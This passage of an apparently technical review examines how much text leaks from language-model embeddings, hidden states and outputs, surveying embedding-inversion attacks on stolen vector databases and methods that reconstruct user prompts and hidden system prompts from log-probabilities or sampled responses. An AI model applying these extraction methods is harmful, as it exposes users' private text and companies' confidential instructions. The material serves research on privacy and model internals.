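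An attacker can adapt to noise in the same way. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, note that if the encoder adds noise to every output, vec2text compares a noisy target with a noisy guess, and the error in the difference grows from 0.28 to 0.39. They trained a denoising network on noisy embeddings alone and put it before the inverter and corrector. BLEU rose by about 154% relative to vec2text on the same noisy embeddings, and token F1 rose by at least 32%. The starting scores were low, so recovery is still far from complete, but the result means that earlier tests overstated the protection from noise because they used an attacker who hadn't adapted to it.

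### Attacks that need less preparation

Vec2text needs millions of training examples and a new pair of models for every encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removes that requirement with a method called ZSinvert. An ordinary language model proposes next tokens, and ZSinvert embeds each partial text and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the target. It starts the search with the prompt "tell me a story", and in later rounds it prompts the model for sentences similar to the best result so far. A correction model, trained once and reused for every encoder, then tries to infer the original text from the candidates.

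ZSinvert recovers the meaning better than the wording. Token F1 on web passages was between 50 and 60 for the four encoders tested. In one example, its reconstruction of a passage about the cost of removing a tree was worded differently but kept the height (45 feet) and the price ($450). Noise of 0.01 made almost no difference, as expected if the attack relies mostly on the vector's coarse direction.

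Zhang and colleagues also ran it without the correction model on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each reconstruction leaked "any information" about the email, and it labeled 82% to 92% of them as leaks. That is a very low standard, since correctly guessing that an email is about a meeting might count as a leak. Token F1 was only 21.6 for the encoder with the highest leakage rate.

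Both methods need access to the encoder. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings and doesn't know which encoder produced them. Their method, vec2vec, translates the embeddings into the space of an encoder the attacker has, without any examples of the same text embedded by both encoders.

Vec2vec can translate vectors from one encoder's space to another's only if the encoders arrange texts in similar patterns. Its translator is trained under several constraints. A second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. Translating a vector to the other space and back should return the original. Translation should also preserve the similarities between passages.

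To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues translated 8,192 embeddings at a time and checked whether each was closest to the other encoder's embedding of the same text. On text like the training data, 82% to 100% were, depending on the pair of encoders, though some pairs built on the same underlying model matched almost perfectly without any translation. On medical records, the figure fell to 1% for the worst pairs. Vec2vec also needs a lot of stolen data. In one test, it scored 81% with 50,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder but 1% with 10,000.

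They then ran a zero-shot inverter on translated embeddings of 50 Enron emails. For the best pair of encoders, a language model classified 80% of the reconstructions as revealing some information. Many of these were vague, though. For example, a note that an expense report was ready for approval was reconstructed as a garbled phrase about an upcoming expense statement.

Recent work has further reduced what the attacker needs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which requires no training in advance. A language model proposes sentences, and the attack learns a linear map between the attacker's embedding space and the victim's as it runs. The attacker still has to query the victim's encoder.

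### What a vector can hold and what an encoder puts there

All these attacks have trouble recovering long texts word for word, but Kuratov and colleagues optimised single vectors from which Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens. They scored each token with the correct preceding tokens in place, so an early mistake could not cause later ones.

The limit depended on how predictable the text was. One vector could remove a roughly fixed number of bits of a model's uncertainty, and the model reproduced any text whose total uncertainty was below that number. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens of a novel but only 792 tokens of random words. The limit also depended on the model. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 512 tokens of prose, while Pythia-1.4B, an older model with vectors of the same size, reproduced 160.

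Kuratov and colleagues searched for each vector separately, already knowing the text it had to reproduce. An encoder instead computes its vector in one pass and is trained to place related texts close together. If it gave two paraphrases exactly the same vector, no inverter could tell which one the vector came from, and semantic search would work just as well. Embeddings retain wording unintentionally, because encoders don't merge paraphrases completely.

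The 1,568-token result rules out one explanation for poor recovery, that a vector of this size is too small, but it does not estimate how much text leaks from a search database.

### Words the vector never held

A text inverter can fill gaps using patterns it learned from text, much as Dosovitskiy and Brox's image inverter inferred the colours of grass and sky. Suppose an inverter is given the embedding of "The capital of Austria lies on the Danube" and extracts only "capital of Austria" and "river". It may well still write "Danube", which would make the reconstruction perfect even though that word came from the inverter and not the embedding. For the same reason, models that describe activations in words can add plausible details that the activations don't contain.

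ZSinvert shows how large this effect can be. Its correction model receives only the candidate texts, not the target embedding. For GTR embeddings, the corrected texts contained more of the right words (token F1 rose from 31.8 to 54.4), even though they matched the target embedding less closely (cosine similarity fell from 0.94 to 0.87). Some of the improvement presumably came from combining information from several candidates, and some from learned patterns in web text.

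A simple control is to give the decoder the wrong vector. In *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions about pictures from the picture's embedding alone. The models scored 32.9 out of 100 with the right embedding, 21.1 with another picture's embedding, 20.3 with a vector of zeros, and 22.0 with only the text of the question. About two-thirds of the score therefore required no information about the picture, so reporting 32.9 alone would have been very misleading.

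Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they ran no such control, which makes their 47.4% for health instructions hard to interpret. Many health questions begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Swapping embeddings among the health questions would show how much of the partial overlap comes from stock phrasing. A better test for individual details is to change one to something unlikely. If the embedding of "The capital of Austria lies on the Volga" still produces "Danube", the inverter is filling in the likely river instead of recovering the one in the text.

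Exact matches on ordinary prose are much harder to attribute to lucky guessing. In experiments by Kuratov and colleagues, a language model needed about three bits per token to pin down the text of a novel, so 32 tokens have about 100 bits of uncertainty. They also subtracted the tokens that the model could predict without the vector, which left a gain of about 1,094 of the 1,568 tokens.

Passwords are a useful test because they have little grammar to exploit. Seputis and colleagues recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones exactly from the OpenAI encoder's embeddings. A typical easy password was a first name followed by two digits. An inverter might guess a common name, but there are a hundred possible pairs of digits. The inverter for GTR-base recovered no passwords at any difficulty level.

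## Measuring what the outputs already reveal

The attacks on hidden states and embeddings show how much text those vectors hold, but not whether the model's output holds less. In the earlier colour experiment, a few dozen logits revealed an object's colour even though the answer was only "yes" or "no". Claiming that an output discards something therefore requires first trying to read it from that output, ideally with the same kind of probe on the same examples.

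### From log-probabilities to the final state

The softmax bottleneck, a term from *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), is a limit on what a language model can express, not a loss of information in its last step. If the final state has d numbers, the matrix W has rank at most d, so every logit vector lies in a subspace of at most d dimensions. For Llama-3.1-8B, that subspace has at most 4,096 dimensions in a space of 128,256, so there are next-token distributions that no final state can produce. The limit mainly affects the less likely tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that a model can still identify the most likely token and match its probability as closely as needed.

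None of this loses information about the final state, since the model maps its 4,096 numbers to many more. The slice can also reveal the state's size. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) used outputs from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to estimate the undisclosed size of its final states at about 4,096 numbers.

Services that share scores usually report log-probabilities, which are the logits minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The constant changes from prompt to prompt, but subtracting one log-probability from another cancels it. Suppose each final state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The state (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 1 and 3, and log-probabilities of about −1.41, −2.41 and −0.41. The third log-probability minus the second is 2, and the third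 minus the first is 1, which are the two numbers in the state.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, proved the general version. Recovering a state of d numbers normally takes d + 1 log-probabilities, which for Llama-3.1-8B is about 3% of the vocabulary. Someone who doesn't know W gets the state multiplied by an unknown matrix, but a linear probe can learn weights that undo the multiplication. Given enough precision and training data, a linear probe can therefore read from a few thousand log-probabilities anything it can read from the final state.

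Recovery fails if the chosen rows of W are linearly dependent, and rounding errors spoil it if they are nearly dependent. Nazir and colleagues suspect this happened when they used the first d tokens in the vocabulary, and they got better results with d + 100 random ones. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, point out that the final vector's length before normalisation is also lost, because normalisation puts every state on (or very slightly inside) a sphere.

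Most of the information lost after the final layer is lost when a service shortens the list of token scores, or when a program picks one token and discards the rest.

### What a one-word answer leaves in the logits

The colour experiment was part of a larger study of three models, Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple used ordinary photographs and 2,400 computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, and made blurred or noisy copies of some images. Each question named one object, and the model had to answer in one word. The team probed for facts about that object and about everything else in the scene, and tested the probes on images not used to train them.

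The probes read from three places. The first was the hidden state at whichever layer worked best. The second was a tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer. A tuned lens uses a learned linear map at each layer to estimate the logits the model would give if it stopped there. The third was the final logits, in sets of increasing size. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| What the probe reads | Colour of the named object (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
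|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, "yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| As many final logits as the model has layers | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many final logits | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Only the top 20 logits of each answer (best result) | 0.48 | 1.55 |

A few dozen logits predict colour almost as accurately as the hidden state does, while the "yes" and "no" logits alone are far less accurate. Comparing the hidden state with only those two logits would have wrongly attributed this large gap to the output layer. Counting the other objects took several hundred logits, and even those were somewhat less accurate than the hidden state.

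A few facts could not be recovered from the logits tested. For two attributes of the background objects, the best hidden state gave accuracies of 0.67 and 0.65, while the largest set of logits gave 0.51 and 0.50, with chance at 0.50. These attributes are the study's best candidates for information that the output loses, although the largest set of logits covered only a tiny part of the vocabulary.

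The tuned lens reads internal activations, but it had no clear advantage over the outputs. A set of final logits with as many values as the lens readings scored 0.85 on colour, compared with 0.62 for the lens. The lens was slightly better at counting, with an error of 1.13 compared with 1.27 for the logits.

The colour result needs care because the question sometimes named the colour. Most of the descriptions were two words long, such as "yellow sphere", so a baseline given only the question would probably have beaten chance easily. Fedzechkina and colleagues checked this by separating the attributes that the question mentioned from those it didn't. Probes did better on the mentioned attributes, but with only half as many logits as layers, they also predicted the unmentioned ones with high accuracy. The logits therefore contain details that came from the image alone.

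Their claim that the "yes" and "no" logits already predict an image's noise level with high accuracy seems too strong. It would make sense, since noise pushes the models towards answering "no", but on the generated scenes these two logits reduced the error for Qwen3-VL-8B only from 1.00 to 0.78. With as many logits as layers, the error fell to 0.08.

The other two models behaved similarly, except that Llama-3.2-11B needed more logits. It scored 0.78 for colour from the hidden state, 0.60 from as many logits as the model has layers, and 0.75 from twice as many. The team also tested whether a probe could tell that a photograph contained a person when the question was about something else. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the hidden state gave 0.94, the "yes" and "no" logits gave 0.50 (chance), and the largest set of logits gave 0.92.

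An ordinary user would see much less than this. The study used logits for the same tokens with every image, chosen because they had the highest peak scores in the training data. A service that shares its top 20 log-probabilities gives them for a different set of tokens with each answer. The team simulated this by setting every hidden logit to the value of the smallest visible one. Colour accuracy dropped to 0.48 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.56 for LLaVA-7B and 0.36 for Llama-3.2-11B, but stayed well above chance. Probes could beat chance after training on as few as 100 queries, and improved little beyond about 5,000.

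Fedzechkina and colleagues say that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose 20 log-probabilities. But Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, report that most commercial providers now give only the log-probability of the chosen token. For users of those services, the one-word answer leaves out the colour. The model had no reason to hide it, though, and would presumably have named it in reply to a different question.

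### Recovering the prompt from probabilities

The same comparison is possible for the prompt, which attackers can recover almost perfectly from hidden states. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, were the first to try to recover it from a language model's next-token probabilities. They trained an inverter to reconstruct a prompt from the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens at the position right after it. The inverter got 27% of prompts to Llama-2 7B exactly right, and 23% for the chat version. It got only 8% right for the chat version on programming prompts, which differed from the inverter's training data.

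Much of the evidence about the prompt was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. When Morris and colleagues used only the top probabilities, reconstruction was poor until they included nearly the whole distribution. They also replaced one word near the start of Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the resulting distributions. Long after the replaced word, the model's main predictions could become almost identical while the stored numbers still differed in many bits. We should expect such differences from the injectivity theorem, whether or not the model uses them.

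The inverter also produced details that weren't in the original prompts. One prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* came out. The reconstruction had the same structure but was about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. The inverter evidently recovered the kind of question from the probabilities and filled in an author.

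Nazir and colleagues used the probabilities at many positions instead of one. Their method, PILS, records the log-probabilities of about d + 100 tokens at each step as the model writes its response and gives the whole sequence to an inverter. For Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 24% of prompts exactly from one step, 41% from 16 steps and 51% from 64. On programming prompts, it recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. For Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered only 33% of prompts.

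Later steps help partly because attention can draw on a different part of the prompt for each token. A detail that barely affects the first token may matter a lot to the twentieth. Models also tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt in their responses, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the probabilities and how much from the words. Some prompt words became recoverable just as the model wrote something similar, for example "afraid" when it wrote "fear", but others had no obvious cue.

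PILS was much worse at recovering system prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives a chatbot before the user's message, than ordinary prompts. Its BLEU score was 79 on ordinary prompts and between 8 and 11 on two collections of system prompts. It also needs the log-probabilities of a fixed set of tokens at every step. An attacker could once get these from a service by adding a bias to chosen logits and watching how the output changed, but Ellis and colleagues say most providers have removed that option.

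### Recovering the prompt from text

Many attackers see only text. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who sees one response to someone else's prompt from one who can query a service repeatedly to learn its system prompt. The second attacker can gather far more information.

In *Language Model Inversion*, an inverter trained on sampled text recovered no prompts exactly. A year later, *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) described an inverter that used 64 responses to the same prompt. It recovered 21% of prompts to Llama-2 Chat and 41% of prompts to the original Llama-2. In the same paper's tests, the earlier method that used the full probabilities at one position recovered 27% and 28%, respectively.

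The samples could outperform the distribution they came from because they covered many positions, while the distribution covered only one. Sixty-four chat responses of up to 64 tokens contain at most 4,096 tokens. At about 15 bits per token for this vocabulary, they could hold up to 61,000 bits, nearly as much as it takes to store one activation of Llama-3.1-8B. The real amount is far lower because the responses resemble each other, but it is still much more than one word holds, so anyone describing what "the text" discards should specify how much text they mean.

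The inverter did better with more varied responses. Its BLEU score was 57 when they were sampled at a temperature of 1.5, compared with 45 at a temperature of 1. A higher temperature adds noise to each token, but at a low temperature the model gives nearly the same response every time, so extra responses add little. Going from 64 responses to 256 barely changed the score, possibly because the inverter had trained on sets of 64 and was bad at using more.

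The newest method reconstructs a prompt from a single response. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a language model to write backwards, predicting each token from the ones that follow it. They generated the training text by starting the target model from every token in its vocabulary and letting it continue for up to 256 tokens, which took about 38 million tokens per pass. They then fine-tuned the backward model on 400 real prompts and the target's responses. Given a response, the backward model continues into the prompt that came before it. The attacker doesn't need probabilities, but needs the target's tokenizer to recover exact tokens.

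PTP scored 64.8 on "exact match" for Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, and 17 for Llama-2 7B Chat. The Qwen score is well above the 51% from PILS, but the two probably don't measure the same thing. Token F1 is 100 for any prompt recovered exactly, so the average F1 can't be lower than the percentage of prompts recovered exactly. PTP's average F1 for Qwen was 63.6, which is lower than its "exact match" score, so that score can't be the percentage of whole prompts recovered. It may be the percentage of tokens that match in the right position.

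| Method | What the attacker sees | Score for Llama-2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | All 32,000 probabilities at one position | 23% of prompts exact |
| Nazir and colleagues | About 4,200 log-probabilities at each of 64 positions | 51% of prompts exact |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text of 64 responses | 21% of prompts exact |
| Suhail and colleagues | Text of one response | 17, apparently a token-level score |

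When Suhail and colleagues compared PTP with the 64-response method's design on Qwen, PTP still did much better on the same score (64.8 against 25.4). The older design was slightly ahead on measures of similarity in meaning. The test had only 100 prompts.

One of their examples shows why a single response can be enough to recover the prompt. A user asked how to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies, and the response began by advising them to reach out to competitors to gain insights into their pricing strategies. One of the backward model's seven attempts matched the prompt exactly. The other six were different questions that could have led to a similar answer, and an attacker could not have been sure which one was right.

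### What repeated sampling costs

Estimating probabilities by counting sampled tokens is cheap for likely tokens and very expensive for the rest.

A token with a probability of 0.001 has a 0.999ⁿ chance of not appearing in n samples. With 1,000 samples, the number used in a test of factual answers discussed later, the chance of missing it is still 37%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 samples, or in general about 3/p samples for a token of probability p.

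Seeing the token once or twice says little about how likely it is. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p) / (np)),

so estimating 0.001 to within about 10% takes roughly 100,000 samples. If the service also reports the log-probability of the token it picked, one appearance gives the exact value, and about 3,000 samples will usually do.

Raising the sampling temperature makes rare tokens appear more often. At a temperature of 1, a token with a probability of 0.5 is 500 times as likely as one with a probability of 0.001. At a temperature of 2, the ratio shrinks to the square root of 500, or about 22, and anyone who knows the temperature can convert the results back to a temperature of 1. But some services drop all unlikely tokens before sampling, so no number of samples will reveal them.

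Rebuilding a whole distribution from samples requires seeing every token at least once. For Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, that would take about 1.6 million samples on average even if all tokens were equally likely, and real distributions are far more lopsided, so they would take more. Ellis and colleagues wanted only to estimate the size of a model's hidden state, which required the log-probabilities of a shared set of tokens across many prompts. They chose strange prompts that made the model's predictions unusually spread out, and set the temperature to 2. For models with billions of parameters, they still needed more than 200 billion tokens, and their estimates were off by 23% on average.

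Returning only text, with the temperature set to zero, stops anyone from rebuilding the distribution by sampling, though the text can still repeat the prompt. Morris and colleagues called this setup the only foolproof way to protect a prompt, but PTP's results with single responses suggest that "foolproof" was too strong.

Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that users could recover the leaked information through repeated sampling. This is possible in principle, but it could take too many samples to be practical. A model told to reply in one word puts nearly all of its probability on "yes" and "no", and the logits that revealed the colour belonged to other tokens. If one of those tokens has a probability of one in a hundred million, a user would need about 300 million answers to the same question about the same image to have a good chance of seeing it once.

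## Where information drops out on the way to the output, and why it was kept

According to one influential theory, a trained network should have little left to lose at its output. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and Zaslavsky applied to deep networks in 2015, defines the best representation T of an input X as one that keeps whatever X reveals about the target Y and drops the rest. It minimises

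I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where β sets how many bits about the input one bit about the target is worth. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued in 2017 that training includes a compression phase, in which the layers progressively discard input information that doesn't help to predict the target. If a model only has to say whether a picture contains a sphere, its late layers should hold little about anything else.

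Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018. They found compression in networks whose units flatten out at a maximum and minimum value, but generally not in networks with ReLU units, which could generalise well without it. Also, if a deterministic network gives every input in a finite set a different activation at each layer, I(X; T) is the same at every layer, so any measured compression comes from the rounding or noise used to estimate it. Language models almost surely give different prompts different activations, so the hypothesis is only interesting for them if it concerns readable information.

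Fedzechkina and colleagues give two reasons to expect less compression in language models. First, residual connections add each layer's result to the running vector, so information stays there unless a layer removes it by writing its negative. Second, a general-purpose model has no single target. After answering "yes" about the sphere, it may have to describe the whole picture.

### Information that later tokens need

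A model trained only to predict the next token still has a reason to keep information that doesn't help predict that token. For example, suppose a source emits a random bit, then a second random bit, then their exclusive-or (0 if the two bits match, 1 if they differ), and then starts again. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third.

| Bits so far in this cycle | Next bit | What a predictor must remember |
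|---|---|---|
| None | 50/50 | Only that a cycle is starting |
| 0 | 50/50 | The first bit was 0 |
| 1 | 50/50 | The first bit was 1 |
| 00 or 11 | 0 | The next bit is 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | The next bit is 1 |

A bottleneck that kept only information about the next bit would merge the second and third rows, because the next bit is equally uncertain in both. The predictor could then no longer determine the third bit, which would add one bit of prediction error per cycle.

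A reader who joins midstream doesn't know where in the cycle the source is. The best such a reader can do is keep a probability for each of the five rows, called a belief state, and update it after every bit x:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η is the list of probabilities, T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting x while moving from each row to each other row, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. After a single 0 or a single 1, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if that next bit is 0, the one after it is 0 with probability 2/3 if the first bit was 0, and 1/3 if it was 1. The two belief states therefore have to differ before the difference affects any prediction.

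In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on this source, which has 36 possible belief states, and used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from the activations. Distances between the recovered belief states closely matched the distances between the true ones (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). The recovered distances matched those between next-bit predictions much less well (R² of 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that were not needed for its next output.

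The regression failed at every layer taken separately, including the final one, and worked only when the team joined the activations from all layers into one long vector. A longer vector is easier to fit, so this is weaker evidence than success at a single layer would be. The failure at the final layer makes sense, because attention at later positions can read the first bit from a lower layer, so the bit never has to reach the output at its own position. For another source, whose belief states can be worked out from the next-token probabilities, a single layer was enough, and the belief states were still present at the final layer.

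*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later refined the theory by examining how attention modifies the ideal updates, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extended the approach to interacting agents.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary open models that had not been trained on such sources. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden sources, and the models had to infer the pattern from the prompt. At the best layer, linear probes for the belief state reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of sources, the activations predicted the belief state better than the true next-letter probabilities did, so they contained information beyond the next-letter prediction.

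Balcells and colleagues also changed the belief state inside the model at the last ten positions. In the final third of the layers, this moved the model's output towards the predictions that fitted the new belief. But a belief state includes the next-letter prediction, which alone could explain the effect. They leave open whether the rest of the belief state influences later predictions, so the extra information can be read from these models, but nobody has shown that the models use it.

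The models also seem to lose some information about the source before the output. For most combinations of model and source, a tuned lens on an inner layer predicted the next letter better than the model's output did. But the team trained the lens on the true probabilities, which the model was never given, so some of this advantage may come from the lens's training.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. Jerpelea had a Google model write ordinary text while steering its activations in one of eight directions, and usually switched direction after about 20 tokens. A small transformer trained on the text had to infer the current direction from slight shifts in wording. A linear probe on the transformer's activations identified the direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the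 text was made. The probe's R² for the full belief state was only 0.49, and a network trained on text with random switching reached 0.41. Most of that 0.49 could therefore be reached by recognising the eight styles without knowing which tended to follow which.

### Rhymes prepared in advance

Rhyming verse is a more familiar case in which a model benefits from preparing for later tokens. Anthropic studied a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model's activations at the line break already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. Suppressing that representation changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. When the researchers injected a different planned word into a sample of 25 poems, the line ended in that word 70% of the time.

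In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested more than ten open models and found that a rhyme can be decoded from a model's activations at the line break even when the model doesn't use it there. In the largest models of all three families they studied, linear probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though the 95% interval was wide (48% to 78%) because there were only five pairs of poems. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it almost never did. Those two models still used the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and the copy at the line break may be there only because the model attended to that word.

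*What's the plan?* reports that steering at the end of the preceding line changes the rhyme in many models, and calls this kind of planning universal. The two results may be compatible, because the end of the line can include its last word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that Qwen-3 models can represent "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a" before it, but even the large ones seldom plan far ahead when completing couplets.

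Information about later tokens can also be a by-product. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish pre-caching, where a model computes something at one position because it will help at a later one, from breadcrumbs, where the computation that helps predict the next token also happens to help later. Ordinary training rewards both, because it also adjusts the computation at earlier positions to reduce errors at later ones. Wu and colleagues' myopic training removes that part of the training signal. A myopic model can still read from earlier positions, but training never adjusts the computation there to help later ones.

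They first built a task that requires pre-caching. At each position n the model receives a random number xₙ, and with probability p it has to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

Otherwise it repeats xₙ. A two-layer network has difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and add them up later. The ordinary model learned to do this, with an error between 0.003 and 0.096 depending on p. The myopic model's error was between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error of a model that always answers zero.

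On natural text the difference was small. A GPT-2 model with ordinary training had a prediction error of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for the myopic version and 5.33 for one that could not read earlier positions at all. Myopic training therefore lost only about 6% of the benefit of context, which suggests that breadcrumbs account for most of that benefit. The gap grew with size among Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The measured gap in those models may be too small, since they had ordinary training before the myopic training began. Today's models are far larger, and the rhyme experiments suggest that some of them prepare more for later tokens.

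### Cancelling contributions

In the sine task, the stored values stayed in the residual stream until the final matrix, where they had no effect on the output. Information can remain in a model without affecting the answer because the answer depends on only a few weighted sums of the final vector. Suppose two numbers in that vector both rise by 3 when a photograph has grass in the background, and the score for "dog" gives one a weight of 1 and the other a weight of −1. Their contributions cancel, so the score doesn't change, but a probe that reads either number can detect the grass.

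Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, measured such cancellation. If a change to the input affects the output through several contributions t₁, t₂ and so on, the interference ratio is

R = (Σtᵢ)² / Σtᵢ².

The ratio is 0 when the contributions cancel completely, below 1 when they partly cancel, and above 1 when they reinforce each other. Shu split the 512 final units of a pet classifier into those that raise the score of the chosen class and those that lower it. Across 444 photographs, the ratio averaged 0.906 for changes to the background and 1.089 for changes to the animal. The cancellation is mild, since a ratio of 0.906 makes the net effect only about 5% smaller than it would be with no cancellation or reinforcement.

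The ratio also depends on how one groups the units. Treating all 512 units separately gives a ratio of 9.26 for the same background changes, which means strong reinforcement. Cancellation is also not specific to irrelevant information. In one vision transformer, the ratio was nearly the same for background textures (0.284) as for random changes to the activations (0.277), while another kind of transformer slightly reinforced textures.

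The intervention is better evidence. Shu used one set of inputs to find units that opposed the effect of an edit, then weakened their response to the edit by 10% on new inputs. If these units were cancelling the edit, weakening them should increase its effect on the output, and it did. In the vision transformer, the effect of a background edit grew by about 0.0002 logits, which would change the probabilities of two equally likely answers by about 0.006 percentage points. In two small language models, where Shu swapped real words in the prompts and weakened opposing attention heads, the increases were larger, at 0.018 and 0.070 logits. The experiment confirms that opposing units exist, but it doesn't show that they account for much of the information missing from an answer.

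Units that suppress information for one answer can promote it for another. Weakening one group of these units in the vision transformer increased the background's effect on the choice between a coot and a brambling, but reduced its effect on the choice between a black swan and a ruffed grouse. The scores for both choices came from the same run of the network. Information that is irrelevant to one output can therefore matter to another, which is a good reason for a general-purpose network to keep it.

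### Late layers that override an earlier answer

Information can also affect the output at one stage and then be outweighed by what later layers add. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models up to 40 labelled examples of a task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, followed by a new item to label. In some prompts, all the labels were wrong in a consistent way, with every positive review marked negative and vice versa.

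The experiment used the logit lens to follow the answer through the network. This method applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the activations of an earlier layer and, unlike a tuned lens, needs no training. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples in the prompt were correct or false. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy in the two cases diverged around layers 13 and 14 on nearly all the datasets. After that, it rose with correct examples and fell with false ones.

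Halawi and colleagues then switched off all of GPT-J's layers after the sixteenth. Average accuracy rose from 37.4% to 47.7% with false examples and fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%, with correct ones. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers raised accuracy with false examples almost as much, to 47.6%, while switching off only the other components raised it to just 38.0%. Some of the heads in the late layers attended to the false labels and copied them. Removing just five heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9% over 14 datasets.

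The early layers did not have the whole correct answer, since 47.7% is far below the 65.5% that GPT-J achieved with correct examples. The improvement was also much smaller in GPT-NeoX, a larger model, where accuracy rose only from 45.2% to 46.1%. The "wrong" answer is arguably the right continuation of the prompt, because after forty reviews with reversed labels, the next label will probably be reversed too. The late layers override the label the model would otherwise give, but they may be doing what next-token training rewards.

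### Finding the layer where information is lost

Researchers usually locate a loss by training the same kind of probe at every layer, on the same examples, and finding the layer where its accuracy on new examples drops. A logit lens provides a second accuracy curve for comparison. If the lens stops giving the right answer while a probe still finds it, the information is present but something else is determining the output. Halawi and colleagues' lens results can't rule this out, so the correct label might have remained readable through the final layer.

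Information may move to another position, so a drop in the probe's accuracy doesn't prove loss either. In Ma and Rui's experiments, probes on the last word of the first line did best in early layers and worse in later ones. In Gemma-3-27B, the position that controlled the rhyme shifted from that word to the line break around layer 30, so probing only the word could wrongly suggest that the model had lost the rhyme. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Replacing only what those heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, close to the 63% from replacing the whole activation.

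Information can also change form. If one layer stores the exclusive-or of two random bits and the next stores only the bits, no information is lost, but a linear probe for the exclusive-or now does no better than chance, as in the earlier coin-flip example. Shai and colleagues mention a real case, a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the exclusive-or task perfectly but lacks the linear arrangement of belief states they found in trained networks.

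A more flexible probe can detect re-encoded information, but it might also compute the property itself. Researchers can avoid this problem with an intervention that replaces the activation at a layer after the drop in probe accuracy with one from an input where the property is different. If the model's answer changes to match, and no other difference between the inputs could explain the change, the layer still had the information in a form the model could use. If the answer stays the same, the information may be gone, but it may also be at another position or be irrelevant to that answer.

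Accuracy sometimes drops and then recovers. A position that has lost information can regain it through attention to other positions that still hold it, though the data-processing inequality rules out recovering information that every position has lost. When Balcells and colleagues altered the belief state in early layers, later layers often restored the original prediction, so the original information must have survived somewhere the intervention had not reached.

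## Probing for knowledge the model does not state

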